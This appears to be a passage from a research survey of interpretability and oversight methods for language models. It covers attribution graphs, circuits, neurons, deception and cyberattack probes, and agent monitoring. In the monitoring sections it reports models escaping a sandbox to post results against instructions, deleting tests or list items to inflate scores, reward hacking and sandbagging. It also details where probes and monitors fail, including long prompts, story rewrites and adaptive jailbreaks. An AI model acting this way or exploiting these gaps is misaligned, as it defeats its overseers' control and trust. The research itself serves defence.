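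The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They computed an attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". An important part of the circuit was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected features for the rhyme and the meaning to come together at the end of that line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed into features at the end of the second line that raised the score for that word.

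The graph suggested that the model had picked out candidate endings in advance. To test this, the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" features at the line break and let the model write the line again. It wrote a sensible line that ended in "habit" instead. They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. The model wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" but no longer rhymed.

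A strong enough push towards a word might change the ending wherever it was applied. The team therefore repeated the "green" intervention at different tokens, one at a time, and measured the probability of the final word. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect.

The planned word influenced the words leading up to the line's ending as well as the ending itself. In the graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line to wording that suited "habit".

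Finally, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the matching word in 70 per cent of cases. In one case, adding the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

The suppression experiment is the best evidence of planning, because it removed something the model had computed for itself. The 25 poems show that the model can use a planned word if someone supplies one, but not that it would have planned in each of those poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

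*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to check for planning that are much simpler than a transcoder with millions of features, and applies them to rhyming poems and question answering. This fits the case Lindsey and colleagues make for their own method. Simple tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but researchers have to think of it first, and Lindsey's team had guessed wrong about planning.

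### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the rhyme study was one of these successes. They call the published cases a biased sample and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of what is missing is in the error nodes, which stand for computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers can see that an error node affects other nodes, but not what it represents or what caused it. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku to write password-stealing software. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was so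 unlike its training data. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write such text on purpose.

Fixing the attention weights creates another gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between positions but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but omits how an induction head found the earlier "Sally", which was by matching the "Aunt" before it. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention through pairs of interacting features and add these explanations to the graphs.

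Inactive features can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact, a researcher would need to know what had suppressed these features, but a standard graph shows only active features.

These gaps limit what auditors can conclude. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss an important safety-relevant computation, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

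### Several circuits for one behaviour

An account that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

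They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000. Many were incompatible with each other. For example, a network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps.

When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. The problem may therefore be less severe in language models, which perform many tasks. However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros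 from ones.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the problem to language models, proving that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model scores its answer well above the alternatives, these circuits also give the same answer. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a method can also find a substantially different circuit when its examples are replaced with others that mean the same.

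Some of this variety comes from the models, not the methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup attention heads, which contribute more when a researcher removes the heads that normally perform the task. The paper also reviews evidence of consistency, such as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model, uses much the same circuit in English and Spanish to make verbs agree with their subjects.

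How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux, Portet and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. An engineer who wants to change one answer may need to find only one circuit that works. But someone who argues that a model has lost a dangerous ability because its circuit is gone also needs to rule out other circuits that could produce the same ability.

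Interpretability methods can also explain something that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately left out a statistical correction, standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the people's emotions. Similarly, SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. In the rhyme study, one such alternative was improvisation, which would not predict the results of the experiments at the line break.

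### Hours of work for a single token

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in an attribution graph within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours. Follow-up experiments take longer. Anthropic says in its plain-language account of the work that the analysis takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, and that both the method and the analysis must improve before they can handle reasoning thousands of words long.

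Explaining an agent's long run would take far more work. At a hundred active features per token, a 10,000-token transcript contains about a million feature activations, not counting the connections between them. Researchers would also need to know which token to explain, because a decision to delete a file might form gradually, long before the command appears.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls studying transcripts with SAE features "unwieldy", partly because many features track only grammar or particular words. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features that responded most strongly were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature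 was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. Picking out a particular turn from ten was less accurate with these features (74 per cent) than with ordinary ones (95 per cent). Averaging also discards the order of events within a turn, so the features can help researchers find a suspicious passage but not trace the steps that led to it.

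### The return to single neurons

SAEs and transcoders became popular because researchers had largely given up on reading neurons directly, but in 2026 several groups returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. They needed only about a hundred neurons to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task, and they also found the steps from city to state to capital in neurons.

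Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they can do different jobs. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

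Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. In language models, some apparent mixtures had developed step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

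In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements from another Qwen model, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a language model given a description could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject.

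Anthropic's study came out later the same month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it raises the score for "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

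The results from Goodfire and Anthropic support each other, but they measure different things. Cammarata counted a neuron's jobs across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts it contributes at one moment. A neuron could add "John" in one context and something unrelated in another, and still pass the Anthropic test each time.

If neurons are this readable, researchers may be able to skip the transcoder and avoid some of its reconstruction error. They would still have to explain how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Researchers would also need to explain attention separately, because it determines what information reaches a neuron. And they would have to account for one behaviour having several circuits, since Méloux, Portet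 and colleagues found thousands of interpretations in networks where they could inspect every neuron.

The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Labelling all these neurons correctly would give a researcher a very long list, but it wouldn't show which neurons mattered for the model's answer.

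Labels also don't show how a model will behave in circumstances the labelled examples did not cover. The blogger testingthewaters, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), contrasts the Goodfire results with the field's original hope of explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating problems. Researchers label a neuron based on the texts they have run through the model. A neuron that responds only to invoices in those texts might also become active halfway through a long and unusual task, and researchers could not learn this from its label.

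## Probes: detecting a property in activations without explaining it

A company that only wants to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack can train a linear probe, which scores the model's activations for that one property. The company can do this without labeling neurons or tracing a circuit, but it won't learn how the model reaches its answer.

### Building a probe

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built a deception probe for a small open-weight Llama model. They started with pairs of prompts that contained the same true fact, such as the reclassification of Pluto. One prompt in each pair told the assistant to be honest and the other to be deceptive. They cut the last five words from every fact so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely.

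Next they ran the model on each prompt and recorded its activations at one layer, but only for the words of the fact. If they had included the instruction, the probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

The third step is to fit a formula that turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The score would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. The probe would flag this activation at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The 0.82 doesn't mean that 82 per cent of such cases are deceptive, because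 half the training examples were deceptive and real traffic has a very different mix.

An even simpler way to find w is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Either way, the probe scores every token, and its designers have to combine these scores into one for the whole text. The best way to do this depends on which tokens contain the evidence. Bajwa and Poesio also built a probe for high-stakes situations, which worked best when it took every token into account. Their probe for sycophancy worked best on the last token alone, because the sycophantic and candid replies in their data differed mainly in the final word.

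The last step is to test the probe on new kinds of data. Researchers usually report the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On facts held back from training, three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes scored 1.000. On new scenarios where, as in training, the honest and deceptive examples differed only in their instructions, the best probe scored 0.992. On role-play scenarios where the answers also differed, the best score was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the model's size partly explains the low score, since an earlier probe on a much larger Llama model had scored 0.964 on the same scenarios.

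### Present in the activations, but not always used

Barez and colleagues give three reasons not to treat an accurate probe as evidence that the property it detects causes the model's output. First, a model may represent a property without using it. A model adding up a restaurant bill written in French probably also represents the language, so a probe could read the language from its activations even though the sum doesn't depend on it. Second, the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the property in its training data. Third, a probe with enough adjustable parameters can fit noise and so appear to find information that isn't there.

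Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by steering with the probe's direction or ablating it. Bajwa and Poesio steered their model while it read ordinary, low-stakes conversations. When they asked the model whether the stakes were high, strong steering shifted its answer by more than the usual gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. But steering hardly changed the replies the model wrote. Another language model rated how high-stakes they were at 2.4 out of 10, against 1.7 without steering. These ratings are rough because they came from 24 replies per setting and nobody had checked the rating model against human ratings.

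The direction that detects a property best may also differ from the one that steers best. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression (the fitted formula above) gave the better detector on new data, but the difference of averages gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The high-stakes probe read layer 20 of 32, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a true-or-false probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B into features. It ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped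 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe therefore relied partly on features the model used, but its weights alone did not show which ones.

Ablating the direction a probe found can leave the same information elsewhere in the model, because a model may hold it in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests for this by training a new probe after each deletion and removing that probe's direction too, until no linear probe does better than chance. It then compares the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions, since any large deletion harms a model.

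Some directions pass a causal test convincingly. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), found a direction for refusal in several open-weight models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general ability tests stayed near normal.

A probe used as an alarm doesn't have to pass that test, but its direction must stay correlated with the harm, including in conversations unlike those in its training data.

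### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect users who ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Many harmless requests look similar, such as a student's question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, or a programmer's request to check some code for weaknesses. The probes read only the user's input, at a layer halfway through the model.

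The team trained most of its probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, but real prompts can be far longer. The harmless prompts in the long test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code from public repositories. The harmful ones had an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short attack request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is 4.5. In a 900,000-token prompt it is almost exactly −1, about what a harmless prompt would score. The averaging probe missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, still missed 88 per cent.

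Using the highest-scoring token instead of an average prevents harmless text from diluting the score, but a stray high score is more likely among a million tokens. One probe of this type flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts. The design that the team selected for further tests computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so an attack still stands out but a single odd token counts for less.

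| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
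| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

The weighted error combines these results with those on several other test sets. Because attacks are rare, it counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. One variant of the probe had an error of 2.50 per cent, lower than the 3.71 per cent of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but higher than the errors of Flash and Pro. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless write that this variant outperforms all the language models.

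The selected probe was weak against attacks that unfold over several turns, missing 26 per cent, and against attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42 per cent. Flash missed about half as many of each. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the length problem but made training 22 times as expensive.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. The model has already computed its activations to answer the user, so a probe adds only a small calculation. The team estimates that this takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language-model monitor needs. The team also combined the two methods, using the probe's score alone when it was very low or very high and sending the uncertain prompts to Flash. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the computation, although the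 error bars overlap.

Google has since put probes of this kind into its user-facing Gemini products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports similar results. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks almost as well as a separate monitor built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining a probe with a separate monitor improved robustness and cut costs. Neither kind of monitor is secure against a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did little to stop people who adapt their prompts until one gets through.

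### Deception probes and unfamiliar lies

Deception is harder to label than a request for help with a cyberattack, which is visible in the prompt. The same sentence can be a lie, a joke or a line in a play. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, much as Bajwa and Poesio did. They then tested the probes on ten sets of more realistic scenarios.

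The standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood. On a set of questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, the same probe scored 0.374. That is worse than guessing, so honest answers usually got higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have treated honesty as deceptive when the role called for a lie.

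The team trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens, to see which mattered most. The wording of the instructions explained 71 per cent of the differences in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent. Asking a model to "tell a white lie" and asking it to "conceal something" apparently produce different directions. The best all-round probe raised the average score only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They also built new test sets for 16 known types of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three for only half of them. A developer choosing a matching probe would also have to know in advance which type of deception to expect.

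Probes trained on examples from the test sets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore did contain something that separated honest answers from deceptive ones, but the standard training examples hadn't taught the probe to detect it. The near-perfect probes may have learned quirks of each test set, so they don't prove that deception has one clean signature that a probe could find with better training data.

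*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case of this failure. Truth probes trained only on cooperative answers scored close to zero when the model answered deceptively, which means they got nearly every comparison backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of answer scored 1.000 at the same layer. The first group had probably learned something that matches the truth only when the model is honest.

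False alarms also follow a pattern. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless falsehoods. The model was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only", or played an actor rehearsing an excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes flagged between 87 and 100 per cent of these cases. They wrongly flagged less than 36 per cent of cases in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie. When the model spoke as a peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe flagged 96 per cent of the answers and the other 4 per cent. The researchers conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception, and not to an intention to deceive. They caution that other probes may behave differently.

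Some properties may be even harder to detect with probes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. This gave them a label for each reply, which ordinary models don't provide. They tried ten linear probes on the activations from before the symbol appeared, and none reliably predicted it. They had built the probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, so part of the failure may come from the retraining. Companies face the same difficulty when they update a model and keep using their old probes.

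### Ordinary probes against SAE features

An ordinary probe can use any pattern in thousands of numbers, including accidental ones. An SAE provides fewer, more recognisable features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore expected a probe built from a few SAE features to avoid relying on accidental patterns in the training data and to work better on unfamiliar prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 and published the results as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

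The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to ignore its safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different sources of prompts, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful-looking prompts harmless.

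The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

One reason is that the SAE loses information. An ordinary probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05 when the researchers trained it on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. They also considered that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much.

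SAEs did help with cleaning the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe, since it might otherwise have learned the punctuation and done worse. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, where nobody yet knows what to label.

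Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAE probes did better on some of them, but adding SAEs to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in the datasets about as well as SAEs. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, objects that such comparisons mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may underestimate SAEs in real use. This objection applies less to the DeepMind study, which deliberately tested unfamiliar prompts. After these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

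### Rare harms and a second check

Google weighted false alarms so heavily because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a probe flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

Catching the last five harmful conversations would barely change this, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would remove about 9,000 false alarms. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which were language-model monitors, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. In its 2026 study, the company set its monitors to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of real chats. Even at that rate, they would refuse about a thousand conversations per million, nearly all of them mistakenly if harm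 is as rare as in this example.

Operators can instead send everything the probe flags to a second, more careful check. This check only has to read 10,094 conversations, about 1 per cent of the traffic, so it can be an expensive language model or, for a smaller service, a person. If it has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and its errors are independent of the probe's, it keeps about 86 of the 95 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Almost half of the remaining flags are then real.

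That result holds only if the two checks' errors are independent, which is unlikely because both tend to get the same conversations wrong. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary coding prompts but 14 per cent of harmless security questions, and the selected probe also did much worse on the security questions. If most of the probe's 9,999 false alarms were such questions, a second check like Flash would keep about 1,400 of them instead of 100, and only about 6 per cent of the remaining flags would be real.

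Using a second probe would probably be worse. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on different instructions to detect evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types of deception. The correlations between the probes' scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, so agreement between two of them would be little more evidence than the result from one.

Shared blind spots have a smaller effect on the number of catches. Both checks have to flag a conversation, so the total is 85 if they miss entirely different cases and 90 if the second check also misses every case the probe misses. An attacker who finds a disguise that fools either check can push the total far lower. An operator can measure the combined false alarm rate without assuming independence by testing the second check on harmless conversations that the probe has flagged, rather than on ordinary traffic.

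## Monitoring what a model writes and does

When a probe flags something, a language model that reads the text often does the second check. This kind of monitor doesn't need access to the monitored model's weights or activations, so it can also work without a probe. Companies use these monitors mainly for agents, which produce far more reasoning, tool calls and results than people could read.

### From log to alarm

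A prototype test in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) follows the usual steps. METR gave an agent an ordinary job, such as looking up the number of votes in an Austrian election, and a side task to do unnoticed, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. Software logged the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and, for some agents, the chain of thought.

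A second model, the monitor, received this log, a description of the ordinary job, and instructions on what to look for. The instructions did not identify the side task. The monitor returned a written review and a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the run was to deserve a flag.

METR turned that number into a decision by having each monitor score innocent runs, in which the agent had only the ordinary job, and setting the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 per cent of them. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so the monitor would have flagged a run that scored 0.15. As with a probe's score, the number only has to be higher for suspicious runs than for innocent ones.

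The last step is to act on the flag. The software can block a tool call if the monitor finishes before the call takes effect, but a monitor that reads the log afterwards can only help limit the damage. OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use ran after the agents had acted, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that faster checks might eventually run before they act. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user.

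By August OpenAI was running monitors in stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. The investigators examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitored.

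### What people still do

People write the monitor's instructions, choose the threshold and label the runs used to test it. Once the monitor is in use, they read only a tiny part of the material. OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is at most one alert for every 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

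People also decide whether to stop a run. Under the August arrangement, the most serious alerts page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Reviewers may not be able to work out in that time what an agent did over several days, so it matters that the work stops when they are unsure. With the monitor for long sessions, the user made the decision, and could dismiss the alert and let the model continue. The user probably knows best what the task required, but also has the strongest wish to see it finished.

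Somebody also has to look for what the monitor missed. OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, but this is a fairly easy test to pass, because employees report only what they happen to notice. UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. Manual review can find cases that an automated monitor missed, but nobody could do it for tens of millions of runs.

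### When the action is enough, and when it isn't

Some misbehaviour is obvious from the log. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a program and the agent deletes the tests that the program fails, a monitor can flag the deletion without any information about the agent's reasoning.

Other actions are wrong only because of what the user asked for. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results publicly. Programmers make such submissions all the time, so a monitor that saw only the final action would have had no reason to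 flag it. The monitor also needed to see the user's instruction and what the model had done in the previous hour. OpenAI concluded that a monitor for long tasks has to judge where a sequence of actions is heading, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

In the hardest cases, even the full log of a model's actions fits an innocent explanation. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer in a test of dangerous abilities may not know the right one, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The answer is the same in both cases, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought can tell sandbagging from ignorance if the model wrote out the correct answer and a plan to give a different one.

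Distinguishing cheating from failure is a common version of this problem. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches fictional orders with delivery records and sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In one illustration with six orders, three scripted runs all score 100 per cent with only half of the orders correct:

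- in one run, the agent works on all six orders but makes mistakes in three;
- in another, it works on three and marks all six complete;
- in another, it works on three and removes the others from its list.

The final report on the shortened list is literally true, so a monitor that read only the report would have little evidence of the removal. The tool calls show the removal but not why the agent did it, and Kezendirane accepts that labels based on behaviour cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

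### Adding the reasoning

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task as intended. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a language model could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading the agent's chain of thought, and that this could work much better than reading only the agent's actions and outputs.

Later tests have mostly had similar results. When METR hid GPT-5's reasoning from its monitors, they caught an average of 52 per cent of the runs in which the agent completed its side task, compared with 80 per cent when the reasoning was visible. Seeing the reasoning helped less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors already caught it very often without them. The smaller gain may therefore be weak evidence about the value of reasoning in general.

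Monitoring the reasoning alone can also fail badly. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and it earned more reward by favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude. In a coding task, the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

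By the end of training, the models were reward hacking in 87 per cent of runs on average. The monitor saw the prompt, the purpose of the task and the reasoning, but not the output, and flagged only 18 per cent of the hacking runs. In some runs the reasoning was mostly about keeping within the word limit, but the answer was three times as long as allowed, which a program that counts words would always have caught.

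The biased scores would be harder to catch from the output. A score of 0.9 for Gemini's response and 0.1 for Claude's could be an honest judgment of that pair. An operator would have to compare many runs to see the bias, because neither the reasoning nor a single action would be enough to reveal it.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model guess from the training runs what the reward favoured, and added that description to the prompts during training. The models then wrote about the reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the metric. The 18 per cent shows that a monitor should see the actions as well as the reasoning whenever both are available. It is not an estimate for commercial models, because the models in the study learned to cheat from deliberately flawed rewards.

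### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

Earlier studies measured monitorability in different ways. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper OpenAI announced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), proposed a common set of 13 evaluations, of three kinds, in 24 environments.

An intervention test changes something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint about the answer, and the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change influenced the model. A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. An outcome-property test uses outputs with a property that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict that property from the reasoning or the actions. This last kind comes closest to what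 an operator needs, because a model that readily mentions a hint might be less open about sabotage.

The metric, which OpenAI calls g-mean², combines two rates:

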